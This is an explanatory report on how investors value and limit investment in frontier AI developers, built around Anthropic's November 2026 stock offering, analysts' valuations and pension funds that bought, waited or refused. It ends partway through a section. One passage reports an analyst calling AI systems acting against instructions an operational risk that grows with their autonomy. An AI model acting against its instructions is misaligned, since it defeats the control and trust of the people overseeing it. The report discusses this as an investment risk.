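# How investors and funders assess, price and restrict investment in frontier AI developers whose risks are hard to measure

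## Who funds frontier AI developers, and why their risk is hard to measure

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, reason and program across many fields. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Training and running these models takes enormous amounts of computing power, which the companies pay for partly out of earnings and partly with money from investors, lenders and business partners. Some of the companies also tell these funders that their products could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm beyond anything the company, its insurers or its investors could pay for, up to human extinction. Nobody can yet reliably estimate how likely that is.

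Funders must decide whether to invest even though the risks are hard to measure. The general public faced the same decision in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares on the stock market. Before first selling shares this way, a company must publish a prospectus, a document describing its finances and risks. Anthropic's was 335 pages long, and Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages devoted to risk, compared with 38 in SpaceX's.

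### Who supplies the money

Venture firms buy shares in young private companies, expecting many to fail and counting on a few to repay the losses many times over. Fortune reported, in a headline beside Nolan's *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* (2026), that the venture firm Sound Ventures had turned $435 million into an Anthropic stake worth $7 billion, about sixteen times what it invested.

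Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, and pension funds, which invest for future retirees, have far more money to invest and tend to invest later. Temasek, Singapore's state investment fund, has a technology investor working from San Francisco. Pension funds often own developers indirectly, through the venture funds they back or, once a company is publicly traded, through index funds, which buy the shares on a published list. All of these are institutional investors, which manage other people's money, and many must meet a legal standard of care.

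The cloud and chip companies have more complicated motives. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power, and Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom sell the chips that provide it. They buy shares in developers, and the developers buy computing from them. At the November offering price, Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic shares, according to The Tech Portal. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Customers who came through Amazon's and Google's clouds brought in 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, according to Reuters, cited in 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*. Amazon and Google also train their own models, so one company can be Anthropic's shareholder, supplier, sales channel and competitor. Such a company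 has reasons to invest that a pension fund lacks, so its investment is weak evidence of how safe the shares are.

Lenders are repaid with interest but gain nothing extra if the developer does very well, so they care mostly about whether it survives. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that rating agencies grade Anthropic's bonds BB+, one notch below investment grade, and that its junior debt, which is repaid last, yields around 8.5%. Other lenders finance the data centres that developers rent. Some of Anthropic's earlier funders held convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. These notes became more valuable as the company did, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a cost under accounting rules. That cost made up $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion loss it reported for the first half of 2026.

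Governments seldom buy shares directly. They take part through their sovereign wealth funds and as customers, and they would probably bear part of any loss too large for companies and insurers. Philanthropies mattered more at the start, when OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations. Charitable money is now small compared with the other sources. Anthropic is itself set to become a source of charitable money, with 5% of its shares due to go to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

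### The Anthropic offering of November 2026

In its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, Anthropic and its banks started by marketing 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. After receiving a large volume of orders, they sold about 980 million shares at $83. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any IPO on record and more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June.

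The banks also used their full option to buy another 147 million shares at the same price. This lifted the total to $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to selling shareholders, according to the closing announcement from Anthropic (2026). Alongside the public sale, seven companies (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought $26.0 billion of stock at $83 a share in a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers. Their class of share has no vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The two sales totaled $119.5 billion.

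At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only issued shares, or about $1.5 trillion including those that employees, noteholders and others had a right to receive. Mint's *Anthropic shares tumble 10% after blockbuster IPO, erase debut gains* reported that investors had asked for seven times as many shares as were on offer, and that more than half of the institutions that bid got none. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Wipes Out Post-IPO Spike* (2026) reported that private individuals received less than a fifth of the shares on offer.

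Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 at $111.50, 34% above the offer price. They touched $115.10 and closed the day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, then fell along with most other AI stocks. On November 24 they closed below the offer price for the first time, at $81.91, and the next day they hit a low of $73.85. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* described a six-session rally up to December 3, when the stock closed at $121.04. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%* put it at about $126 the day after, roughly 70% above the low nine days earlier.

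Reporters attributed the November fall to commercial worries. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) listed doubts about whether AI spending would pay off soon enough, political obstacles to building data centres, and a leadership crisis at Nvidia. It also reported that small investors traded about $772 million of the shares on the first day, the most for any IPO debut since the research firm Vanda began counting in 2012. It cited an estimate by the analytics firm Intropic that index-tracking funds could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year, which would make many savers funders of a company they never chose.

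### How the other developers pay

OpenAI is still private. It raised $122 billion in a single round, The Information reported, and in March 2026 it said it was worth $852 billion. It has also committed to paying hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power in the coming years. OpenAI hopes to list in 2027, but for now outsiders have no prospectus to help them check how it will meet those commitments.

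SpaceX sold shares at $135 each in June and raised $85.7 billion, including the proceeds from its banks' option to buy more shares. Buyers got a single stake in rockets, satellite internet and xAI. SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic under agreements worth up to $120.5 billion that run into 2029, so some of the money from Anthropic's investors will pay for a rival's equipment.

Google and Meta make most of their money from advertising and fund their models largely from that income, though Google announced plans in 2026 to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Investors cannot buy Google's advertising business without also buying its AI laboratory. An investor who wanted to avoid frontier AI would have to sell two of the largest companies in almost every stock index, and would still own many of their suppliers.

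### Discounting and diversification

Investors value a company by estimating what its future profits are worth today. They reduce each future sum by a yearly percentage, the discount rate r, which is higher for riskier profits. A payment C that arrives in t years is worth C / (1 + r)^t today. At 5%, $100 in ten years is worth about $61 today, and at 10% about $39. If the company also has a chance h of being wiped out in any given year, leaving nothing for shareholders, the payment's value is multiplied by (1 − h)^t. With a 10% rate and a 2% yearly chance of ruin, the $100 is worth about $31.50, the same as at a discount rate of a little over 12% with no chance of ruin.

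Diversification means spreading money over many holdings so that one failure does little damage. If a hundred shares each had a yearly return with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 40%, and their returns were independent, an equal mix of them would have a standard deviation of only 4%.

Share prices tend to move together, and diversification cannot remove the risk they have in common. If each pair of those hundred shares has a correlation of 0.25, the portfolio still has a standard deviation of about 20%, and adding thousands more shares barely lowers it. On November 20, when Anthropic fell about 10% during trading, Nvidia lost about 6% and AMD over 8%, so an investor who owned all three was less diversified than the number of companies suggests.

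### Knight's distinction

The sums above require someone to supply numbers such as h. The American economist Frank Knight wrote the classic account of when this is possible, *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). One of his examples was the champagne maker, who cannot tell which bottles will burst in the cellar but knows from experience what share of them will, and can treat the loss as a regular cost of the business. Knight used "risk" only for cases like this one, where people can work out the odds from the logic of the situation (as with a fair die) or from a long record of similar events. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such record, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty.

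Knight also thought that profit came from uncertainty. People can insure against a known risk, so competition leaves little reward for bearing it, but someone who judges well when the odds are unknown may earn a great deal. An investor could see this as a reason to back a frontier developer.

Not everyone accepts the distinction. The statistician Leonard Savage argued in the 1950s that a person who chooses consistently acts as though they had a probability for everything, including events that have never happened. That may well be right about one person, but two careful people can still arrive at very different probabilities, with no record to settle which is better. In the example above, the $100 is worth about $38 if the yearly chance of ruin is 0.1%, and about $23 if it is 5%.

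### Four kinds of risk

How far past cases can help depends on which risk an investor has in mind.

**Ordinary business risk** is the chance that the company grows too slowly, loses customers or cannot pay its bills. Anthropic had promised to buy or lease about $895 billion of goods and services, nearly all of it computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its revenue rises and falls with use, while many of its costs are fixed. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, although revenue grew by 47% between the two quarters.

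There are many past cases to compare with frontier AI developers, including the telecoms companies that laid too much fibre in the 1990s, but they are a loose fit. Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) attributed investors' difficulty in valuing the company to its short public record, and the estimates support this. The research firm New Constructs said that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion, about a tenth of what buyers paid (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Financiers nonetheless discuss this kind of risk most readily. At a conference before SpaceX's listing, The Information asked a panel of them what dangers they saw in the AI boom. They were nearly silent at first, then talked about slowing demand, regulation and opposition to data centres.

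**Liability and regulation** come next in order of difficulty. Anthropic has already paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) also lists a Federal Trade Commission demand for information and Anthropic's promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. Tobacco and asbestos litigation gives some idea of how big such bills can get, but there is little record of claims for harm done by AI systems. Insurers, who estimate losses from past claims, had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in American general liability policies by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

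National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares AI with cyberattacks, which insurers first covered unintentionally, then excluded, and finally insured under dedicated policies. As claims accumulate, everyday liability risk from AI could become measurable in the same way.

**Catastrophic harm from the company's own models** has no precedent. Anthropic names the possibility in its prospectus, and David Hsu, a Wharton professor, told CBS News that "this is not an ordinary technology risk" (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Smaller incidents have occurred. In September 2025, Anthropic detected Chinese state-sponsored hackers using its Claude Code tool against roughly 30 targets, a few of them successfully, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

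Analysts cannot estimate the frequency of large AI incidents from that of small ones, as seismologists do with earthquakes. Seismologists have long records from many places that confirm how the two are related, but AI has no comparable records, and the models change every few months. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, so most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on people who never bought any.

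**Harm from one developer can spread to the whole market**, and investors cannot escape that risk by avoiding a particular company. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the entire industry's reputation and bring stricter rules, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The nearest parallel is probably nuclear power. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for about three decades, though orders had already been falling.

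Financial crises and pandemics show how far whole markets can drop, which helps investors estimate the size of such a loss but hardly helps them estimate its likelihood. In the most extreme case, the choice of investment stops mattering. Comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, thezvi observed that the two would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

### Four responses

Investors who agree on all of this still disagree about what to do. Some think a fund may take any risk if the likely return is large enough to make up for its best estimate of the chance of disaster. Others would wait or refuse to invest, because they think nobody should risk other people's savings on odds that no one can state. Others want funds to own shares and use their votes, letters and meetings to press for safeguards. Some think investors should supply money and accept limited control, leaving safety decisions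 to founders or to trustees with no financial stake.

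## The case for buying at a price that allows for the risk

Investors who favour buying point out that Anthropic described its dangers publicly before it sold shares on the stock market, so anyone who read the warnings could offer less money or none. On this view, a buyer can rely on a best estimate of the odds of a disaster, as long as the price leaves room for error and the holding is small enough that losing all of it would barely affect the fund's results. Funds have long bought shares in drug developers and oil explorers on these terms, though those companies tend to fail for familiar reasons.

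Supporters add that not investing is also risky. If a few AI companies end up earning a large share of the world's profits, a pension fund that owns none of them will have less to pay its retirees.

### Who has bought, and why

GIC, a Singaporean state investor like Temasek, is among the largest buyers. UA.News' *Singapore's GIC intends to retain investment in AI company Anthropic* lists funding rounds in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion, February 2026 at $380 billion, and May 2026 at $965 billion. GIC invested a total of more than $4.5 billion, and its stake was worth about $15 billion at the offer price.

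GIC plans to keep its Anthropic shares. Chris Emanuel, who heads its technology investments, wrote the day after the debut that the fund invests "through the IPO and beyond". Chong reports in *'IPO and beyond'* that Emanuel said Anthropic had repeatedly stood out in conversations with customers, and that its technical ability, mission and emphasis on responsible development had added to GIC's confidence. GIC also helps Anthropic with infrastructure and owns part of Ode, a company that helps businesses use Anthropic's technology, so its interest in Anthropic extends beyond its shares.

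The Danish pension company PKA first invested in Anthropic a couple of years ago and added money in later rounds. Its investment director, Mads Skaaning, said in B.T.'s *Anthropics børsnotering giver pensionskasse milliardgevinst* (2026) that when AI took off, PKA looked for ways to invest in it and found promising start-ups as well as listed companies. Days before the listing, PKA expected a gain of 1.5 to 2 billion kroner, or 0.3% to 0.4% of the roughly 500 billion it manages. Another Danish fund, Industriens Pension, had invested about 19 million kroner through a venture fund and expected the stake to be worth 567 to 763 million.

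Seven of Swedbank's pension funds bought shares in Anthropic's public offering. The shares made up about 0.3% of the funds' stock holdings, according to Portfolio's *Merész húzás az aktívan kezelt nyugdíjalapoktól* (2026), and Äripäev put the purchase at about €6.26 million. The portfolio manager, Pertti Rahnel, said that investors had so far profited from AI mainly through chipmakers and infrastructure companies, and that Anthropic offered a direct stake in a business whose products reach the end user. He considered the offer price favourable. Swedbank named only commercial risks, saying that Anthropic has to keep growing fast, secure enough computing power and become more profitable against strong competitors.

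American public pension plans mostly own stakes in Anthropic through the venture firms they back, which choose the companies. The Equable Institute, a non-profit that studies public pensions, found at least 18 such plans with a stake, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's record IPO nets huge windfall for L.A. investors* (2026). They include CalPERS, the fund for California's public employees, and plans for Los Angeles police officers and firefighters. The same article cites The Information's report that pension plans in Los Angeles and Orange County had committed money to Spark Capital, whose Anthropic stake is now worth about $11 billion. CalPERS's venture investments totaled $8.73 billion, S&P Global (2026) reported, which is under 2% of the more than $500 billion the fund manages.

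Demand for the offering was about seven times the supply, but that figure may overstate real interest because bidders who expect a small allocation often ask for more than they want. Rahnel's funds got less than they had hoped, so their 0.3% reflects rationing as well as caution. Toomas Arak, head of financial markets at the same bank, Swedbank, warned in ERR News' *Estonian investors unable to subscribe to Anthropic IPO shares* that fear of missing out can cause herd behaviour. Heavy demand had not protected buyers elsewhere. When Anthropic listed, the ten largest American listings of 2026 were on average 20.5% below their offer prices, according to Financial Times figures in Dagens PS's *Tre lärdomar från Anthropics rekordnotering*.

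These buyers mostly cited growth, customers and Anthropic's market position when they gave the press their reasons. Only Rahnel commented on the price, and none of them gave a figure for the chance of serious harm. To see how a price might allow for such risks, one has to look at the methods analysts use.

### How buyers reach a price

The quickest way to value a developer is to divide a similar company's value by its yearly sales and apply that ratio to the developer's own sales. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook (2026), in *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, calculated in June that Anthropic, at its $965 billion valuation, was valued at 20.5 times its annualised sales (the current rate of sales, scaled up to a year). OpenAI was valued at 26 to 34 times its sales and xAI at 78 times.

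Anthropic looked cheap on those ratios, but only compared with companies that carry the same unmeasured risks. If investors have overpriced the whole group, comparing its members will not reveal it. The group is also so small that one company's filing could affect how another is priced. Fortune (2026) reported the view that whichever of Anthropic and OpenAI filed first would set the benchmark for the other. Rolfes pointed out that if OpenAI turned out to have much thinner profit margins, buyers might pay more for Anthropic, or they might conclude that Anthropic's margins would not last.

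A discounted cash flow valuation starts from the company's own future. The analyst forecasts sales, subtracts costs and new investment, and discounts what remains. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, published one for Anthropic in October, and Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* set out his steps:

1. He expected the market for AI products to reach $5 trillion or more, and Anthropic's sales to reach $1 trillion by 2036.
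2. He assumed profit margins of about 10% on cheap models and 40% on premium ones. With three-quarters of Anthropic's sales coming from premium models, that gives 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 10% = 32.5%.
3. He took off five points for the burden of regulation, which left 27.5%.
4. He assumed that each dollar of new investment would bring in three dollars of sales, so an extra $900 billion of sales would take $300 billion of investment.
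5. He discounted the results at 9.74% a year, which makes a dollar earned in 2036 worth about 39 cents today.

The value to shareholders came to $1.475 trillion. In his best case, with $1.5 trillion of sales, 40% margins and no regulatory burden, it was $4.04 trillion. In his worst case, sales reached only $200 billion, the company did not survive, and its value was minus $373 billion, which counts as zero for shareholders.

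The allowance for regulation is the only step where the dangers of AI plausibly affect Damodaran's valuation, since a serious accident would probably bring stricter rules. He later raised that allowance and his estimate of computing costs, and arrived at about $1.35 trillion, or $77 a share. In Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*, he said it "terrifies" him to be so close to the bankers' price of $83. He wants to buy well below his own estimate because it may be wrong.

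Rolfes worked backwards from Anthropic's $965 billion valuation to what the company would have to earn to justify it. Assuming a 12% discount rate and 3% annual growth after 2030, he found that it would need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after all costs and investment) in 2030. With $130 billion, for example, the company's value in 2030 would be 130 × 1.03 / (0.12 − 0.03), or about $1.49 trillion, which is worth about $950 billion after four years of discounting. Rolfes estimated that Anthropic would need sales of $345 billion to $450 billion to produce that much cash, at least seven times its sales rate in the middle of 2026. He noted that no software company of this size had sustained such growth.

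### Why Morningstar and Melius disagree

Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, valued Anthropic at $92 a share before it listed. On the first day of trading, Ben Reitzes of Melius Research set a two-year price target of $155. At a 12% discount rate, that target is worth about $124 today, so the difference in time frame accounts for about half of the gap between the two figures.

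The other half comes from sales. Khan forecasts growth of 47% a year, to almost $360 billion in 2031, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic IPO*. Reitzes expects about $430 billion as early as 2029, according to AktienCheck's *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). Khan's forecast implies sales of roughly $170 billion to $220 billion in 2029, depending on how early the growth comes, so Reitzes expects about twice as much or more. But Reitzes uses a lower multiple. He values the company at six times its 2029 sales, while Khan's total of $1.7 trillion is about eight to ten times the 2029 sales his forecast implies.

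Reitzes is optimistic partly because, by his account, Anthropic's cost of running its models fell from about two dollars for each dollar of sales in 2024 to 14 cents recently. He expects customers to use Claude more as each task gets cheaper, with operating margins eventually above 30% and earnings above $5 a share, according to Asianet Newsable's *How High Can ANT Stock Go?*.

Margins matter as much as sales. Pierre Ferragu of New Street Research forecasts about $500 billion of sales in 2030, not far from Reitzes's path, but he expects Anthropic to keep only around 15% of that as operating profit and set a price target of $105. Scott Berg of Needham expects long-run margins above 35% and set a target of $150.

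| Analyst | Value per share | Sales forecast | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damodaran | $77 now | $1 trillion in 2036 | 27.5%, before he raised the allowance for regulation |
| Khan (Morningstar) | $92 now | almost $360 billion in 2031 | not stated with the valuation |
| Ferragu (New Street) | $105 target | about $500 billion in 2030 | around 15% |
| Berg (Needham) | $150 target | growth above 150% in 2027 | above 35% in the long run |
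| Reitzes (Melius) | $155 in two years | about $430 billion in 2029 | above 30% in time |

Goldman Sachs was even more optimistic about sales, forecasting $685 billion for 2030, but it helped run the offering and so had shares to sell. It did not expect free cash flow to turn positive until 2030.

None of these disagreements is about safety. Khan says the outcome depends mainly on how quickly businesses adopt AI and whether models keep improving as developers train them with more computing power. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* names three developments that could prove the firm wrong: free models nearly as good as the best, small models that run on people's own devices, and public opposition that limits data centres. The list does not include a serious accident, which could well cause the third.

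### Weighing several futures

An investor can describe several futures and give each a probability instead of settling on one forecast. Suppose an investor thinks that in five years a developer will be worth $6 trillion if things go very well, $2 trillion if they go fairly well and $0.3 trillion if they go badly. She puts the chances at 20%, 50% and 30%. The average is 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.3 = $2.29 trillion. She wants a return of 12% a year, so the most she should pay today is $2.29 trillion divided by 1.12 five times, or about $1.30 trillion.

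Then a friend who is just as well informed says she has given the best case too high a probability, and moves ten points from it to the worst case, so the chances become 10%, 50% and 40%. The average falls to $1.72 trillion and today's price to about $0.98 trillion, a quarter less. If the friend is right and she has already paid $1.30 trillion, she should expect to earn a little under 6% a year, about half of what she wanted. If the friend had moved ten points the other way, the price would have been about $1.62 trillion.

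Neither can prove the other wrong, so she would do better to treat her answer as a range of roughly $1 trillion to $1.6 trillion. Her guess about the best case matters most, because that case accounts for more than half of her average even though she gave it only a one-in-five chance.

A small chance of catastrophe has a modest effect on the price. If an investor adds a 5% chance that a catastrophe leaves the shares worthless, and reduces the probabilities of the other three futures proportionally, the price drops by 5%, to about $1.23 trillion. With a 1% chance, it would be about $1.29 trillion. People who favour buying can fairly say that misjudging the chance of catastrophe by a factor of five costs an investor less than an ordinary mistake about growth. But this calculation counts only shareholders' losses, and it doesn't show whether market prices account for catastrophe at all.

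The analysts' ranges are wider than hers. Khan's worst case for Anthropic is $25 a share and his best is $188, so someone who bought at $83 could lose 70% of their money or more than double it. In June, Rolfes's scenarios ran from $180 billion to $1.65 trillion.

### Ratings and scorecards

Morningstar summarises this spread in an uncertainty rating, which for Anthropic is Very High. Under the firm's general method, a share with that rating gets five stars, the top recommendation, only when it trades at or below half its estimated value, which is $46 for Anthropic. This rule allows for uncertainty without requiring anyone to identify its source. Anthropic's lowest price in its first two weeks was $73.85, so an investor who waited for five stars would not have bought in that time.

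Rolfes's scorecard rates companies out of ten in five categories, with no separate category for safety. The overall score gives a weight of 25% to the quality of sales, 20% each to efficient use of capital, governance and lasting advantages over rivals, and 15% to independence in computing power. Anthropic scored 8.2 overall and OpenAI 4.8.

Anthropic got 8.0 for governance, but Rolfes said the score could end up anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5 once the company published its prospectus, the widest range of the five. He wanted to know whether Anthropic's legal structure was settled, whether the founders would have voting control, and whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake and elects four of the seven directors, would keep its status. These questions matter for shareholders' rights and the timing of the listing, but the answers would be little help in judging whether anyone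 would stop a dangerous release.

The scoring method also limits how much governance can affect the total. If Anthropic's governance score fell from 8.0 to 5.5, its total would drop by half a point, to 7.7. Even with zero for governance it would score 6.6, still well ahead of OpenAI, because strong sales make up for weak oversight. That may be reasonable for ordinary governance problems, which cost shareholders a little each year. It makes less sense if poor oversight could lead to an accident that destroys the company, since strong sales would not offset that.

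The prospectus, published since, discloses that a special founder share gives the founders voting control, which answers one of Rolfes's questions. Damodaran called the structure "a value discounter" in a post quoted by NDTV's *Ahead Of IPO* (2026), meaning he would pay less because of it.

In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes described AI systems acting against instructions as an operational risk that grows as the systems gain more freedom to act. He said it could hurt investors through lawsuits, regulation, security costs, delays and lost trust. An analyst could roughly estimate the cost of each and subtract it from the forecast. Rolfes also told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards would slow product releases, so safeguards can appear as a cost in a valuation too.

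### Keeping the stake small

If the inputs to a valuation are guesses, a small holding protects a fund better than a low price does. Swedbank's funds had 0.3% of their stock holdings in Anthropic. When Anthropic fell to $73.85, 11% below the offer price, those holdings lost about 0.03%. The rise to $121.04 added about 0.14%. Press.lv's *Деньги пенсионных фондов без спроса вложили в ИИ-гиганта* complained that Swedbank had put pension savers' money into a risky company without asking them, and that they had lost nearly 15% of it by the end of November. Its calculation started from the first day's closing price of $97.17, but the funds had paid $83, and the price on November 30 was $82.79.

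Small stakes can grow. Industriens Pension's 19 million kroner investment grew at least thirtyfold, and New York City's pension funds had only about $7 million of their $330 billion exposed to Anthropic before it listed but will automatically own more as it joins the indexes they track, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*. A fund that wants to limit its exposure has to keep checking its holdings and sell when one grows past the limit.

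A limit on Anthropic alone leaves out most of what a fund would lose in a bad year for AI. AP7 Såfa, the default choice in Sweden's state pension system, has almost six million savers. In June 2026 Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together made up 14% of its main stock fund, which also borrows money to buy more shares, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropic nära teckningskursen*. Nvidia closed down 14% on the day after Anthropic's debut. If the fund still owned as many Nvidia shares as in June, it lost about 7.9 billion kronor on them that day. VCCircle's *Anthropic's $1.5 tn debut rewrites venture capital rules* reported that Alphabet and Amazon own about 28% of Anthropic between them, so many savers already hold some of it indirectly. To estimate how much an AI disaster would cost, a fund manager has to add up all of these holdings, and a 0.3% stake in Anthropic may be the smallest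 of them.

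## The case for waiting or refusing until the risk can be judged

PFA, Denmark's largest pension company, considered Anthropic's offering and decided not to invest. Other investors have also turned down shares in frontier developers, or asked a developer to postpone its listing. These investors differ in what would change their minds. Some would reconsider once they knew more or the company had dealt with certain problems. Others would accept a cheaper share or one that gave its owners more say. A few would not invest on any terms because they object to the funding itself.

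### Not yet

Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, oversees the city's finances, including pension funds that pay benefits to more than 750,000 people. CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO* reported on October 15 that he had written to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asking him to delay the company's US IPO. Levine wrote that the company should work on the risks instead of "proceeding headlong with its IPO".

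Levine built his argument on Anthropic's own statements. According to Boursorama's *Risques de l'IA* (2026), he wanted a pause until the company had dealt with problems it had itself raised about safety, governance and the pace of development. He reminded Amodei that he had called in September for slower development so that researchers could understand the risks of new models, and he cited the warnings in the prospectus. Amodei had urged prudence about the pace of development, and Levine thought he should show the same prudence about "the timing of an IPO" (quoted in Daily Sabah).

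Levine's argument does not depend on an estimate of the chance of a disaster. If the people building a technology say they do not yet understand it, outsiders can hardly claim to understand it. The argument is weaker as a reason to delay a share sale, because Anthropic could list and still slow its research, or stay private and speed it up. Postponing the listing would also have left investors with less information, since listed companies have to publish accounts every quarter. Neither CNA nor Boursorama reported a test for deciding when Anthropic had done enough, and without one a delay could last indefinitely.

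Levine's funds had only a tiny stake in Anthropic, held through private equity, so he had little money to withhold. The city's index funds would buy the shares whatever he thought of the timing. The next day, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) relayed a post on X saying that the company had opened communication with him. Anthropic listed about five weeks later.

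SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, urged Morgan Stanley, one of the banks selling the shares, to postpone the offering. On November 10 it published a letter urging buyers to be cautious.

PFA also chose to wait, but for mixed reasons. Rasmus Bessing, its director of responsible investments, called Anthropic an incredibly exciting investment with very large potential. Krog (2026) reported in *Danmarks største pensionsselskab siger nej* that PFA was still sitting out at first because the price was higher than the market had expected, PFA already had a lot of money in technology, and the uncertainty was great. PFA planned to follow Anthropic closely after it listed.

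Bessing added that he could not remember investment material with such a wide range of possible outcomes, from AI helping to solve some of humanity's biggest problems, such as disease, to AI threatening humanity. The headline on Krog's article attributed the decision to "too great a risk". But two of Bessing's three reasons would apply just as well to an expensive chipmaker, and he did not claim that Anthropic was less safe than its rivals.

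His point about existing holdings partly answers the worry that a fund without AI shares will miss out on AI profits. A fund with large technology holdings already shares in those profits. If an accident lowered share prices across the sector, the fund would lose money on those holdings, and buying Anthropic directly would add to the loss.

### Not at this price, or not with this governance

AkademikerPension, a Danish fund that manages about $25 billion, has put SpaceX on its exclusion list. It announced the decision on May 29, according to Reuters' *Danish pension fund excludes SpaceX citing governance and valuation* (2026), two weeks before SpaceX went public. The fund calculated that SpaceX was worth at most $1 trillion, even on optimistic assumptions, according to European Pensions' *Denmark’s AkademikerPension excludes SpaceX ahead of Nasdaq debut*. SpaceX went public at $135 a share,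 a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to B.T.'s *Flere danske pensionsselskaber holder fingrene fra SpaceX* (2026). At the fund's maximum valuation, a share would be worth about $76.

Anders Schelde, the fund's chief investment officer, told Schwartzkopff in *Danish pension fund blacklists SpaceX over 'catastrophic governance'* that he would have excluded SpaceX even at a reasonable valuation. Elon Musk would control about 80% of the votes while serving as chief executive, chief technology officer and chair of the board. Schelde called this structure "catastrophic" because of the power it gives one man, not because of the kind of catastrophe that AI developers warn about. On June 4, AkademikerPension's *Eksklusionsbeslutning* (2026) formally set out the fund's reasons, which included SpaceX's conduct as well as its structure.

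The exclusion also covers the part of the fund that tracks an index, so in practice it is stricter than Levine's request to Anthropic. But Schelde said he would like to invest in SpaceX's technologies if the price and governance were acceptable. He also expected OpenAI to enter the fund's index portfolio once it lists and joins the relevant indexes, so the fund doesn't seem to object to frontier AI as such.

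Velliv, another Danish pension company, excluded SpaceX on the day it listed. Ulla Bendiktson, its head of sustainable investments, objected to the combination of SpaceX's valuation and the way the shares were coming to market. She also found the governance terms unusual and more restrictive than those at comparable companies, and worried that shareholders would have very little influence.

Levine had raised similar concerns about SpaceX in May, in a joint letter with New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, and the head of CalPERS, Marcie Frost. Their organisations together manage more than $1 trillion. NYC Comptroller (2026) described the reported structure as the most favourable to management ever brought to American public markets at that scale.

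Objections like these give a company something definite to do. It can change its voting structure, for example, and anyone can confirm the change by reading the company's documents. There is no comparable way to check whether a developer has made its models safe enough.

Investors disagree about whether poor governance should rule out a purchase or only lower the price. Anthropic's founders have voting control, and Aswath Damodaran treated that as a reason to pay less. But a discount is poor protection against a single reckless release, because shareholders without votes cannot stop it and the price will probably have fallen by the time they hear of it.

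### Never

The campaign Stop Funding Billionaires is outright opposed to funding frontier AI developers. People who take this position need not estimate how likely a disaster is. They can hold that no company may gamble with the lives of people who never agreed to it, however good the odds, or that taking part is wrong even if refusing would not change what developers do.

Some large funds already refuse to invest in certain industries on principle. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has long excluded tobacco producers, however profitable they are. But the harm from tobacco is well documented and its benefits are few, whereas frontier AI has many ordinary uses and the worst harms feared from it have not happened. Opponents of funding frontier AI can reply that a possible harm to everyone deserves at least as much weight as the harm tobacco is known to do to some people.

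Investors who refuse to fund Anthropic because its risks can't yet be judged also have to decide which other companies to exclude. They should probably refuse Google and Meta too, and perhaps the companies that supply AI developers with chips and computing power. Excluding one newly listed company costs a fund little, but excluding all of these would make its returns differ noticeably from the market's every year.

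### Bets with unknown odds

Investors who choose to wait can cite economic theory as well as caution. Buyers who rely on a single best estimate share Leonard Savage's view of probability, which Daniel Ellsberg challenged in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961).

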